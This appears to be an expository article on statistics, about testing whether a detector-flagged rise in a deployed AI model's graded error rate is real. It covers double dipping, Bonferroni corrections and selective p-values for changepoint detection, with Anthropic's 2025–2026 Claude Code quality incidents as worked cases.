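# Testing whether a detected shift in a deployed AI model's error rate is real

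## Why an alarm is weak evidence of a change

Companies that run AI models keep checking them after release by having people or software grade a sample of answers, then plotting the share judged wrong each day. When that share rises, the model may have become worse, or the rise may be only sampling variation. Standard tests for comparing two rates assume that the analyst chose the comparison before seeing the data. In monitoring, the analyst usually notices a jump in the plot first, then tests for a change at that date using the same data. A standard test used this way makes the jump look more convincing than it is, sometimes much more. Analysts can correct for this with other statistical methods, or avoid it by testing on data that they didn't use to find the jump.

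### The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026

In March and April 2026 many users of Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, complained, correctly, that it had become worse. Anthropic's postmortem *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of the reasons for its earlier actions until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April the company added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt the quality of the code, and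 removed it four days later. As Willison (2026) pointed out the day after the postmortem, the models themselves were not at fault, since all three problems were in the software around them.

Fifty days passed between the earliest of these changes and the postmortem. Anthropic began investigating reports in early March, but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and neither staff use of the tool nor its evaluations (fixed sets of test tasks) reproduced the problems. The idle-session bug alone took more than a week to find and confirm. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong, and later attributed the problems to deliberate changes to reduce delays and token use. Anthropic rejects the charge that it was not open with its users.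 A week before the postmortem, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported a different theory, that the tool was as good as ever and its users had merely grown used to it and begun to notice its flaws.

That theory was wrong but understandable, because each change affected a different slice of the traffic on a different schedule, and together they looked like broad, inconsistent decline. Two of the faults were active together from 26 March to 7 April, and none were active from 10 to 16 April. A daily error rate for those weeks could have shifted on six separate dates, by unknown amounts, on top of the ordinary noise.

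The only effect size that Anthropic reports also needs careful interpretation. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the instruction to be brief. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt (the standing text that the model receives before the user's request) to see what each line did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models tested. Withdrawing the instruction had no downside, so the drop was reason enough to do it. The figure is weaker as a measurement, because it came from a search over several lines and several evaluations, and Anthropic does not report how many of each there were or how much the scores vary from run to run. The drop is more credible because both models showed it.

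Anthropic eventually identified three faults in its own product, which were better evidence than a statistical test, but a team responding to an alarm has only a graph at first.

### From requests to an error rate

The graph is based on a log of production requests, which are requests from real users. Grading all of them would cost too much, so teams grade a sample. *A practical guide for LLM observability, AI evaluation, and real-time quality monitoring*, from the software vendor LaunchDarkly's documentation, describes language models that judge a configurable percentage of production traffic and return scores and pass-or-fail judgments. The product includes three of these judges, for accuracy, relevance and toxicity. Langfuse's similar tool lets users set rules for which responses go to which grader, by filter and by sampling rate. People also grade responses, but they are slower and more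 expensive.

An audited request is a production request whose response was sampled and graded this way. The error rate is the share of audited responses that the grader judges wrong, and the refusal rate is the share in which the model declines the request. Differences between these rates are in percentage points, or "points" for short, so a rise from 5% to 6% is a rise of one point.

Practice in this area is new. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists detecting degradation and drift among the unsolved difficulties. The paper, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Reliable labels for production responses often arrive late, cost too much, or never arrive. One participant described measuring and recording uncertainty in monitoring as "extremely important and underappreciated,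 in fact, ignored".

If a team audits 400 requests a day for a model whose error rate has long been 5%, the graders will find 20 errors on an average day. Chance alone gives the daily count a standard deviation of about 4.4, so a day with 12 or 28 errors is unremarkable. The plotted rate will swing between 3% and 7% even if the model hasn't changed.

To see past this noise the team compares windows, the ten days before some date with the ten days after it. Each window holds 4,000 audited requests. If the true error rate is 5% in both, the difference between the two observed rates will be zero on average, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) of

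√(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 4,000) = 0.00487, or 0.487 points.

Suppose the monitoring software has flagged a date. In the weak case, the error rate is 1.22 percentage points higher after that date, with about 249 errors compared with 200 in the earlier window. Dividing the rise by its standard error gives z = 2.5. In the strong case, the rate is 1.95 points higher, with 278 errors compared with 200, and z = 4.0.

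### What a p-value promises

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the true error rate was the same in both windows. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. When nothing has changed, a z of 2.5 or more in either direction turns up in about 1.2% of comparisons, so the weak case has a p-value of about 0.012. For the strong case the figure is about 0.00006. (Neither number is the probability that nothing changed. That would also depend on how often the model's error rate changes at all.)

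P-values are useful because they let a team control how often it makes a type I error, which is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. A team that rejects whenever p falls below 0.05 will make this error in 5% of the cases where nothing has changed, and it can make that rate as low as it likes by lowering the threshold. Similarly, over many uses, 90% confidence intervals contain the true value 90% of the time.

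Both guarantees hold for a comparison fixed in advance. If the team had shipped a new system prompt on 1 June and decided that day to compare the ten days on either side, 0.012 would be the right p-value for a rise of 1.22 points. But here the date came from the error rates, so 0.012 and 0.00006 are naive p-values, meaning they are calculated as if the date had been chosen before the data came in.

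### How a detector finds its date

A changepoint is a time when the distribution of the data, here the error rate, changes. A detector is an algorithm that scans the monitoring data and reports one or more estimated changepoints, or raises an alarm. *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection* (Jewell, Fearnhead and Witten, 2021) starts from the most common model for this task. Each observation is a true mean plus independent, normally distributed noise of constant variance, and the true mean is constant except for jumps at the changepoints. Daily error rates from 400 audited requests are roughly normally distributed, but they may not be independent.

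Many detectors rest on the CUSUM statistic, short for cumulative sum. For a candidate time τ, with b days up to and including τ and a days after it, the statistic is

C(τ) = (mean after τ − mean up to τ) / (σ × √(1/b + 1/a)),

where σ is the standard deviation of a single day's rate. The denominator puts all candidate times on one scale. A mean over three days is much noisier than a mean over ninety, and without the correction the largest differences would pile up at the ends of the series, where one side is short. Jewell and colleagues leave out the division by σ, which has no effect on where the maximum falls.

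In the running example σ is 1.09 points. With ten days on each side the square root is 0.447, and a rise of 1.22 points gives C = 1.22 / (1.09 × 0.447), which is 2.5 again. The CUSUM statistic at a given date equals the z-statistic of a naive test at that date. An alarm is weak evidence mainly because the detector searches for the date that makes this number large.

Binary segmentation, which goes back to work by Vostrikova in 1981, computes C(τ) for every possible split of the series (199 splits for 200 days) and takes the τ where |C(τ)| is largest as its first estimated changepoint. It cuts the series there, searches each piece the same way, and takes the split with the largest |C(τ)| in either piece as the next changepoint. It keeps cutting until it meets a stopping rule, such as a set number of changepoints or a minimum size for the statistic. Penalised segmentation instead chooses all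 the changepoints at once, by minimising the squared misfit to the data plus a fixed penalty for each changepoint.

Either way, the detector reports a date because the data before it and after it look different.

### Testing with the data that suggested the test

Double use of data means using the same observations to choose what to test and to test it. Jewell and colleagues state that the z-statistic at an estimated changepoint does not follow a normal distribution under the null hypothesis, so p-values calculated from a normal distribution are wrong.

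As an extreme example, suppose the detector slides a pair of ten-day windows along the log and reports a date only if |z| is at least 2.5. Someone then runs a z-test at the 5% level on the same two windows for each reported date. The test rejects whenever |z| is at least 1.96, so it rejects for every reported date. When nothing has changed, its type I error rate among those dates is 100%. The test therefore adds no evidence to the detector's alarm.

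A detector that searches a log for the largest shift will often find a "significant" one even when the error rate is constant. Suppose a team divides 200 days of audited requests into ten stretches of twenty days and, in each stretch, compares the first ten days with the last ten. If the error rate is constant, each comparison has a 95% chance of not reaching significance at the 5% level. Because the comparisons use separate requests, the chance that none of the ten reaches it is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. A detector that looks only at the most extreme of the ten will therefore report a significant change in about 40% of logs where nothing changed.

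A sliding detector makes many more comparisons than the ten above. With ten full days required on each side, a 200-day log has 181 candidate dates, including those ten. Neighbouring dates share most of their requests, so the 181 comparisons are far from independent, but checking more dates can only raise the maximum. The probability that a value of 2.5 or more appears somewhere among the ten separate comparisons is about 12%. The probability for the full scan is higher, so the naive 0.012 is at least ten times too small. For a value of 4.0, adding up the probabilities at all 181 dates gives an upper bound of about 1.1%. The naive 0.00006 is also much too small, but a team that acts at the 5% level would still act on a value of 4.0, while it should doubt a value of 2.5.

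The search distorts the estimated size of the shift as well as its p-value. The detector tends to pick dates where chance has raised the error rate in the later window and lowered it in the earlier one, so the rise it reports is on average larger than the true rise, if there is one. A team that multiplies the dashboard's 1.22 points by its yearly traffic will tend to overestimate the number of extra errors.

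Using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it is also a problem outside monitoring. In *Inference conditional on selection*, a review of the field, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) call this practice double dipping and trace the worry about it to a remark by Koopmans in 1949. In 1992 Breiman called it "a quiet scandal in the statistical community", and it remains common in neuroscience, genomics and ecology. The review's simplest simulation of the harm has 100 candidates, each with one noisy measurement whose standard deviation is 1. The analyst picks the candidate with the highest measurement and computes an ordinary 90% confidence interval for its true mean, as if that candidate had been chosen before seeing the data. The review repeats this on 2,000 simulated datasets at each of three signal strengths, and does the same for two other kinds of data-driven choice. The entries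 below are the shares of intervals that contained the true value, which should all be 90%.

| What the data selected | No signal | Medium signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest of 100 candidates (the "winner") | 0.85% | 77.9% | 88.8% |
| A region found by a regression tree | 35.8% | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| A pair of groups found by clustering | 37.0% | 85.8% | 90.6% |

With no signal, fewer than one interval in a hundred contained the true mean. All the true means are zero in this case, so an interval contains the true mean only if the highest of the 100 measurements is below 1.645. Each measurement is below 1.645 with probability 0.95, so the probability that all 100 are is 0.95 to the hundredth power, or about 0.006.

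For a team watching an error rate, the row for regression trees is probably the better guide. A regression tree splits data at the point where the outcomes on the two sides differ most. If it can split only on date, its first split is the first step of binary segmentation. The match is loose because the simulated tree could choose from 20 variables, and the interval was for the mean on the higher side of the split rather than for the difference between the sides. Still, the interval missed the true mean almost two times in three, when it should have missed it one time in ten.

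The columns, which vary the signal strength, matter as much as the rows. In the winner simulation, one candidate has a true mean of 3.5 under a medium signal and 7 under a strong one, while the rest have a true mean of zero. At 7 the right candidate wins almost every time, so selection has almost no effect and the ordinary interval does about as well as it should. Neufeld and colleagues describe a common pattern in which ignoring selection does the most harm when the signal is weak. Large regressions in a deployed model will show up under nearly any analysis, but teams want a test for the small and doubtful ones, where the naive test performs worst.

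An obvious fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. Neufeld and colleagues tested it in a simulation where one candidate had a true mean of 4 and all the others had a true mean of zero. Across all the datasets, the corrected intervals contained the true value 98.3% of the time, which was more than required. But in datasets where the search picked a wrong candidate, their coverage fell to 81.1%, and the uncorrected intervals never contained the true value. Average coverage can therefore be high even when coverage is poor in the searches that picked wrongly. A team with one flagged date wants to know about that date, so it has reason to use a selective p-value, which is calculated given that the detector picked it.

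Teams still have to search for the date of a change, because few know in advance when their model will break. Neufeld and colleagues quote the statistician John Tukey: "How can an undetected criminal be put on trial?" The harder practical problem is that much of the searching goes unrecorded. A detector at least has a known list of candidate dates. A dashboard that breaks the error rate down by ten customer groups offers ten comparisons at a single date, and so the same 40% chance of a false positive even if nobody tries another date. Someone who scrolls through the graphs for accuracy, relevance and toxicity, tries seven-day and then ten-day windows, and stops at the first jump that looks serious has recorded only one of the many comparisons they made.

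## Establishing what was chosen from the data

A team can correct only for choices it knows about, so it should start investigating an alarm by writing down every choice that the data influenced. The choices to consider are usually the date, the metric, the user group or topic, the length of the windows, and the decision to look at all. For each, the team should list the alternatives and note whether anyone had already seen the error rates when the choice was made.

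*Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes formal selection by an algorithm, informal selection by looking at plots, and judgements made in hindsight, and notes that a single analysis often contains all three. The paper is about choosing variables for a regression, but the same mix can occur in monitoring. For example, a detector dates the shift to 4 June, an engineer looks at the graph and moves the date to 3 June, and a manager asks to see only the business customers. The software logs only the detector's choice, so people have to write down the other two while they still remember them.

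The decision to run a test can itself depend on the data, which is easy to forget. Suppose a team runs a test only when the error rate has moved by more than one standard error, 0.487 points in the running example. If nothing has changed, the rate moves that far in 32% of comparisons and reaches significance in 5%. About 16% (5 out of 32) of the tests the team runs on an unchanged model will therefore give a false positive. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, use this calculation to motivate their rule that "the answer must be valid, given that the question was asked". To reduce the 16% to 5%, the team must require a z of 2.41 instead of 1.96. The weak case from the running example, a rise of 1.22 points with z = 2.5, still passes, but its p-value rises from 0.012 to 0.039.

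### A release date fixed beforehand

The simplest case is a planned comparison. Before the 1 June release, the team commits to comparing error rates in the ten days before it with those in the ten days after, whatever the dashboard shows. An ordinary test for two proportions is then valid.

The team must have decided to test the release date before seeing the data, not just know the date. Economists have the same problem with Chow's test, a standard test from 1960 for a break at a known date. Hansen (1992) warns that plotting the data to find the date makes the usual p-value invalid, and that choosing the date of a famous event can be just as bad. People believe the oil shock of 1974 slowed economic growth because growth slowed afterwards, so a conventional test on the same data can't show whether the shock had an effect. A team that sees errors rise in early June and then remembers the release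 of 1 June has the same problem.

The plan should also state what kind of change to expect. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) recommends deciding in advance whether an effect will be a step or a slope, and whether it will come at once or after a lag. Choosing the shape from the outcome data makes a random fluctuation more likely to be mistaken for an effect. The paper's example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Earlier evidence suggested that the acute heart risks of passive smoking fade quickly, so the original study assumed an immediate step in hospital admissions for acute coronary events, and it found a drop of about 11%.

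### A date picked from a list of releases

Often the team has no single release in mind. Suppose it made six releases in the period, looked at the error rate around each, and tested the one with the worst change. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/6 = 0.0083. If none of the releases changed the error rate, each has a 0.83% chance of a false positive, so the chance of one or more is at most 5%, even if the windows overlap. The weak case (p = 0.012) is now above the threshold, but the strong case (a rise of 1.95 points, p = 0.00006) is still far below it.

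The divisor is the number of releases the team could have picked, which may be more than the number it tested. If the team would also have acted on a jump in refusals or toxicity, it had 18 candidates, and the threshold falls to 0.0028.

The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 show how hard it can be to list the relevant changes. The three faults and their removal give six dates, but InfoQ (2026) reports that the instruction to keep answers short shipped alongside a new model, Opus 4.7, on 16 April. A test at that date can't separate the effects of the two changes. Other changes may never appear on a list of releases. Anthropic had trouble reproducing the idle-session bug partly because an unrelated change to how the tool displayed the model's thinking suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. A useful list therefore includes experiments and display changes as well as model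 updates.

### A date estimated by a recorded algorithm

When a detector scans the whole log, the team can condition on its output by computing a selective p-value. This compares the observed shift only with shifts from logs in which the detector would have reported the same date.

Fithian and colleagues explain the idea by imagining that the data arrive in two stages. The team first learns only that the detector picked 4 June, and then learns how large the shift was. Only what it learns in the second stage can count as evidence, so the alarm itself can't, even if alarms are very rare when nothing has changed. A shift that barely triggered the detector therefore gives little evidence, while one far larger than was needed to trigger it may give almost as much as in a planned comparison.

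The calculation requires the detector's exact algorithm and settings, the stretch of log it scanned, and the windows used for the test. For binary segmentation, Jewell and colleagues assume that the number of steps was set in advance. A rule can instead choose this number from the data, but the test must then condition on more information and loses power, which is the chance of detecting a real change. If an engineer keeps adjusting the settings until a single clean changepoint remains, no formula for the detector accounts for that choice.

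### A bump on a dashboard

Sometimes a team suspects a shift because someone noticed that a graph looked bad. To condition on this, the team would have to specify which other graphs would have led the same person to choose the same date, metric and user group, which nobody can do. Neufeld and colleagues conclude that unrecorded exploration is unlikely to be suitable for full conditioning, but that splitting the sample works however informal the exploration was. The team should test the suspected date on audited requests that it held back from the dashboard, or on fresh data.

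If neither is available, a Bonferroni correction over everything the person might have picked is a crude fallback. Berk and colleagues developed a more refined version for regression. Their intervals are wide enough to cover every candidate at once, so they remain valid whether the choice was formal, informal or made in hindsight. The team still needs a complete list of what the person could have chosen.

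For the running example, such a list might contain three metrics, two window lengths (seven and ten days) and every possible date in a 200-day log, which makes 1,104 comparisons. The table gives the smallest rise that would be significant after a Bonferroni correction, assuming ten-day windows and a usual error rate of 5%.

| What the team could have picked | Comparisons | Threshold for p | Smallest significant rise |
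|---|---|---|---|
| One planned release | 1 | 0.05 | 0.96 points |
| Any of six releases | 6 | 0.0083 | 1.29 points |
| Any date, one metric and window length | 181 | 0.00028 | 1.77 points |
| Any date, three metrics, two window lengths | 1,104 | 0.000045 | 1.99 points |

The strong case, at 1.95 points, narrowly fails in the last row. The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary because it ignores that neighbouring dates share most of their data. Still, a thousandfold increase in the number of comparisons only doubles the rise the team needs, so a very large regression would pass even if the team counted every comparison in a long search. Leaving ten customer groups off the list would be a worse mistake than including some comparisons that nobody would have made.

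### When the date falls three days after a release

Suppose the team shipped an update on 1 June and the detector dates the change to 4 June. The update may still be responsible, because detectors often miss the true date of a modest shift by a few days, and the update may have reached users gradually. The cause may also be something else that happened on 4 June.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a real case of this kind from August 2025. A bug introduced on 5 August affected about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, and deployments on 25 and 26 August introduced two more bugs. On 29 August, a change in load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, began to send more traffic to the affected systems. A detector monitoring the overall error rate might well have dated the shift to 29 August, three days after the last faulty deployment and more than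 three weeks after the first. If the usual error rate were 5%, a bug that caused errors in all of the affected 0.8% of requests would add only 0.76 percentage points, and a planned test with the running example's windows would miss that increase about two times in three.

How the team should test the June alarm depends on what it wrote down beforehand. If it had already planned to test for a change on 1 June, that test remains valid whatever date the detector gives. But if the error rate rose on 4 June, three of the ten days after the release still have the old rate, so the expected difference is only 70% of the true rise. A rise of 1.95 points shrinks to 1.37, which is still above the 0.96 needed for a planned test. A rise of 1.22 shrinks to 0.85, and the test will usually miss it.

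If the team thought of the 1 June release only because of the alarm, it has in effect picked from its six releases, and the shift measured at the release date must be at least 1.29 points. The team could instead allow each release a lag of zero to three days. That makes 24 candidates, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.0021 and raises the required shift to 1.50 points, but it lets the team test at 4 June, where the shift is not diluted. The strong case passes this test and the weak case fails. The three-day limit has to come from the roll-out schedule or a standing policy, because choosing it to match the alarm's three-day delay would use the data again.

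The team can also ignore the release and run a selective test at 4 June. This would show whether the error rate changed around that date, but not whether the update caused the change. Nearness to a release is weaker evidence than it seems. If six releases are spread over a 200-day log, 24 days fall on a release day or within the three days after one, so a date picked at random has a 12% chance of being one of them.

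### What "no change" means

The null hypothesis also needs a definition, since "nothing changed on 4 June" could mean at least three things.

Taken literally, the null hypothesis of no change on 4 June means that the true error rate that day was the same as the day before. Rejecting it would show that the rate changed on exactly that day. Teams seldom need such precision and rarely have the data for it. Jewell and colleagues report that methods for testing exactly when a change happened have almost no power when the change is modest, because its date is so uncertain.

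A more useful null hypothesis is that the error rate didn't change within h days of the estimated date. The test compares the average error rate over the h days before that date with the average over the h days after. If the true averages differ, the rate must have changed somewhere in these two windows, though perhaps not on the estimated date. The true averages can also be equal even though the rate changed, because a rise and a fall inside the windows can cancel out.

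The test can also use all the data between the neighbouring changepoints that the detector reported. If the detector flagged 10 April, 4 June and 20 July, the test of the 4 June change compares the average error rate from 10 April to 4 June with the average from 4 June to 20 July. Long stretches give precise averages, but rejecting this null hypothesis shows only that the rate changed at some point between 10 April and 20 July. A regression in late April that the detector missed could cause the rejection, and the team would then blame the wrong update.

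For most updates, the version with fixed windows is better. Jewell and colleagues also prefer it for many applications, because the analyst decides how accurately to locate the change and distant changes can't cause a rejection. It also needs less conditioning, since the neighbouring changepoints no longer define the comparison. It may lose little power. On a stretch of human DNA where binary segmentation reported 38 changepoints, 25 were significant with fixed windows and 26 with the neighbouring changepoints as limits.

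A longer window reduces noise but is more likely to include another change. With 400 audited requests a day, a planned test needs a rise of 1.74 points if the window length h is 3, 0.96 if h is 10, and 0.68 if h is 20. In simulations with 2,000 observations and 50 changepoints, Jewell and colleagues tried window lengths of 1, 30 and 50, and found that the length had little effect on power as long as it was large enough. But their changepoints were 40 observations apart on average, and a busy product may change every few days.

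Claude Code in April 2026 would have been a difficult case. With ten-day windows on either side of 16 April, when the instruction to be brief went live, the earlier window would include four days with the idle-session bug, and the later one would include six days after Anthropic had withdrawn the instruction. If the two faults did about equal harm, the averages would be nearly the same and the test would probably find nothing. Four-day windows would avoid both problems, but the error rate would have to rise by about 1.5 points for the test to detect it. The team should choose the window length, h, before looking at the results, based on its release schedule and the smallest change it cares about. Otherwise it should record h as another choice made from the data.

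### Conditional or simultaneous guarantees

Bonferroni and selective tests both correct for the search, but they give different guarantees. A Bonferroni correction over six releases gives a simultaneous guarantee, which means the chance of a false positive at any of the six is at most 5%. A selective test gives a conditional guarantee, which means that among the logs in which the detector picks a particular date where nothing changed, at most 5% lead to a false positive. Either one keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% on average over all the dates the detector might pick, which statisticians call an unconditional guarantee, but a simultaneous guarantee doesn't ensure a conditional one.

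In a simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, Bonferroni intervals contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the search had picked the wrong candidate. When it had picked the right one, they always contained the true value. These figures imply that the search went wrong in about 9% of datasets. In monitoring, a wrong candidate is a date on which the error rate did not shift. The team then blames a harmless update and, because the interval fails more often after a wrong pick, is also too confident about how much harm the update did. Neufeld and colleagues therefore argue for conditional guarantees.

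Goeman and Solari (2022) argue for the weaker, unconditional goal in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*. They treat picking a candidate and testing it as one procedure, because the same analyst controls both steps and only the final rejections matter. For every conditional procedure, there is then an unconditional one that rejects the same hypotheses and possibly more, because dropping a restriction can't make the best available procedure worse. They add that people seldom criticise the usual unconditional error rates for being too lenient.

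The case for a simultaneous test over a conditional one is strongest when the leading candidates are close. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows that, when the analyst picks the candidate with the smallest p-value, the simultaneous test requires that p-value to be small in absolute terms, while the conditional test requires it to be small relative to the next smallest. Suppose two of six widely spaced releases did harm, with p-values of 0.00006 and 0.0005. Bonferroni multiplies the smaller by six and gets 0.0004, which is clearly significant. The conditional test divides it by the larger and gets 0.12, which isn't. The team would fail to confirm an obvious regression because a second one was nearly as bad. Conditional confidence intervals have the same weakness: they are close to ordinary intervals when one candidate wins easily, but can become extremely wide when the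 choice was close, and for some common kinds of selection their expected width is infinite. Neufeld and colleagues accept that an unconditional guarantee may be more realistic where conditioning leaves almost no power.

*Locally Simultaneous Inference* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2022) takes a middle way, correcting only for the candidates that could plausibly have won, given the data. In one example, the analyst examines only the points above a threshold in a series of 1,000 time points, and the confidence band is about 1.5 times narrower than with a full correction. But with two candidates and 90% intervals, the basic version drops the loser only if it trails by about 7.9 standard deviations, so this version would seldom help with a doubtful alarm.

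Goeman and Solari are right that a conditional guarantee reduces power, but they count a rejection anywhere on the list as a gain. Being better at finding changes in March doesn't help a team decide whether to withdraw the 1 June update. Bonferroni is the sensible default for a short list of releases. It is simple, doesn't depend on how the team chose, and raises the required shift only from 0.96 to 1.29 points for six candidates. The selective test fits the decision better when a detector found the date among hundreds, provided the team recorded the algorithm. The team should choose between the tests before it sees either p-value. To run both and act if either is significant, it can test each at 0.025 instead of 0.05.

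## Computing a p-value that accounts for the detection

To calculate a selective p-value, a team needs to know which other logs would have led the detector to the same date. Jewell and colleagues construct other logs from the real one by raising one window and lowering the other, and record which sizes of shift still lead the detector to report that date. This gives an exact p-value if the daily error rates are independent and normally distributed with a known standard deviation. Real logs meet these conditions only roughly, since errors are counts, the standard deviation must be estimated, and neighbouring days may be correlated.

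### Separating the shift from the rest of the log

In the running example, the log holds 200 daily error rates, y₁ to y₂₀₀, each with a standard deviation σ of 1.09 points, and the detector has reported a shift at 4 June. With a window of h = 10 days on each side, the shift is the mean of the ten later rates minus the mean of the ten earlier ones. This is a weighted sum of all 200 rates, with weights of −1/10 for the ten earlier days, +1/10 for the ten later days, and zero for the other 180. These weights form a contrast vector, ν, so the shift is ν·y. The null hypothesis is that the same weighted sum of the true error rates is zero.

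The squared weights add up to ‖ν‖² = 2/h, which is 0.2 here. If the null hypothesis holds, the shift therefore has a standard deviation of σ‖ν‖ = 1.09 × √0.2 = 0.487 points, the same standard error as in the naive test.

The remainder is everything in the log except the shift. It consists of the 180 rates outside the windows, the average of the 20 rates inside them, and the difference between each of those 20 rates and the mean of its own window. The ten differences in a window add up to zero, so nine of them determine the tenth. The remainder therefore contains 180 + 1 + 18 = 199 separate numbers, which together with the shift determine the whole log.

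Under the assumptions above, the shift is independent of the remainder. The difference between two window means is uncorrelated with their average and with the scatter inside each window, and jointly normal quantities that are uncorrelated are also independent. A team that knew all 199 numbers but not the shift would therefore be no better able to predict how large a shift chance is likely to produce.

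The test compares the real log only with logs that have the same remainder. This restriction is needed because the chance that the detector reports 4 June depends on the true error rates throughout the log. For example, if there was a large regression in March, a detector that reports only one date might report that one instead. The true rates are unknown, and the null hypothesis doesn't specify most of them, but fixing the remainder removes them from the calculation.

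### Moving the windows

Let φ (phi) be any value that the shift might have taken. The perturbed series y′(φ) is the log with the same remainder and a shift of φ:

y′(φ) = y + ν × (φ − ν·y) / ‖ν‖².

If φ is one point larger than the observed shift, the formula raises each of the ten later days by half a point and lowers each of the ten earlier days by half a point. To remove the shift in the weak case, a rise of 1.22 points, it adds 0.61 points to each earlier day and subtracts 0.61 from each later one. The other 180 days and the scatter within each window don't change.

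The truncation region S is the set of values of φ for which the detector, run on y′(φ), still reports 4 June. Jewell and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data in which the mean changes after the 100th observation and the observed difference is −1. One-step binary segmentation reports the 100th observation for the original data and for φ = −2, but not for φ = 0. In this example, S contains every value of φ at least 0.2 above or below zero.

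Their Theorem 1 then gives the selective p-value as

p = P(|φ| ≥ |ν·y|, given that φ is in S),

where φ is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖ν‖.

The proof is short. By definition, the selective p-value is the chance of a shift at least as large as the observed one, given that the detector reports 4 June and that the remainder is the one observed. With the remainder fixed, every log still in the comparison is y′(φ) for some φ, so "the detector reports 4 June" means the same as "φ is in S". And because the shift is independent of the remainder, fixing the remainder doesn't alter the shift's normal distribution. That leaves a normal distribution with everything outside S cut away, which is called a truncated normal distribution. (The same distribution also yields confidence intervals for the shift.)

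Rejecting when this p-value is below 0.05 therefore gives the conditional guarantee, with a false positive rate of exactly 5%.

### The running example

Suppose the team has found that, with this remainder, the detector would have reported 4 June only if the difference between the windows exceeded 1.02 points in either direction. That is 2.09 standard errors, and chance alone produces a difference this large with probability

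P(|Z| > 2.09) = 0.036,

where Z is a standard normal variable. Both observed shifts lie beyond the cut-off, so the selective p-value is simply the naive one divided by 0.036. In the weak case, 0.012 becomes about 0.34. In the strong case, a rise of 1.95 points, 0.00006 becomes 0.0017.

The weak case therefore now provides almost no evidence of a real change. Among comparable logs in which nothing changed and the detector still reported 4 June, one in three has an apparent shift at least as large. The strong case is still convincing, because fewer than one in 500 such logs would have an apparent shift as large as the one observed.

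The table repeats the calculation for other cut-offs.

| Detector reports the date only beyond | Selective p, rise of 1.22 | Selective p, rise of 1.95 | Smallest significant rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off (planned test) | 0.012 | 0.00006 | 0.96 points |
| 0.75 points | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 1.33 points |
| 1.02 points | 0.34 | 0.0017 | 1.52 points |
| 1.20 points | 0.89 | 0.0046 | 1.65 points |
| 1.50 points | not reported | 0.030 | 1.89 points |
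| 1.80 points | not reported | 0.28 | 2.14 points |

With the cut-off at 1.02 points, a rise must reach 1.52 points to be significant under the selective test. A Bonferroni correction over all 181 possible dates would require 1.77 points, so the selective test is easier to pass. It becomes the harder test once the cut-off is above about 1.35 points.

### Why a barely detected shift is weak evidence

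The tails of a normal distribution fall so steeply that most values beyond a cut-off are only slightly beyond it. If the error rate has not changed, half of the shifts that exceed 1.02 points are smaller than 1.15, so a shift of 1.22 is about the size to expect from a false alarm.

A real change of modest size would look much the same. Without any selection, an observed shift of 1.22 points is about 23 times as likely if the true rise is 1.22 as if nothing changed. Among logs in which the shift passed the cut-off, it is only 1.3 times as likely. The ratio falls because an unchanged model is unlikely to pass the cut-off, and the test doesn't count passing as evidence of a change. In the strong case, the same ratio for a true rise of 1.95 falls from about 3,000 to about 110, which is still strong evidence of a change.

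A selective p-value of 0.34 is therefore no evidence that the model's error rate is unchanged. If the true rise were 1.22 points and the cut-off 1.02, the test would miss the rise in about six in ten of the logs where the detector found it. The team can't tell from this log whether the rise is real and needs data that the detector hasn't used.

Conditioning discards the most evidence in the last row of the table. With a cut-off of 1.80 points, chance would produce a shift large enough to report at this date in about one in 4,500 logs, yet a rise of 1.95 points has a p-value of 0.28. Goeman and Solari's objection to conditional tests is especially strong here, because an unconditional method would count the rarity of the report as evidence.

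### Finding the region for binary segmentation

The cut-offs so far were assumed, but for binary segmentation a team can calculate the region exactly. *Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection Algorithms with Application to Copy Number Variation* (Hyun, Lin and colleagues, 2018) gives the description of the selection event needed to do this. In its first step, the detector picks 4 June only if the CUSUM statistic has a larger absolute value there than at each of the other 198 possible splits. Each comparison gives two linear inequalities in the daily rates, one for each possible sign of the competing statistic. A one-step search of 200 days therefore gives 396 inequalities, and a three-step search gives 1,182.

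Each CUSUM statistic of the perturbed series is a linear function of φ, so each inequality sets an upper or lower limit on φ. The tightest limits define an interval, and for any φ within it the detector returns the same dates, in the same order, with the same directions of change.

The detector may also report 4 June outside that interval, for instance as its second changepoint instead of its first. Jewell and colleagues find these other stretches as follows:

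1. Start with the interval that contains the observed shift.
2. Move φ just past the end of the interval, rerun the detector on the perturbed series, and calculate the interval that belongs to the new result.
3. Keep this interval if 4 June is among the reported dates, and discard it if not.
4. Continue to infinity, then do the same in the other direction.

The region S is the union of all the intervals kept. With k steps there are 2ᵏ × k! possible combinations of order and direction (48 for three steps), but far fewer normally occur along the path. A team can stop early, once it has passed the observed shift on both sides, and count everything further out as part of S. This can only raise the p-value, so the test remains valid.

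### How one day can decide the p-value

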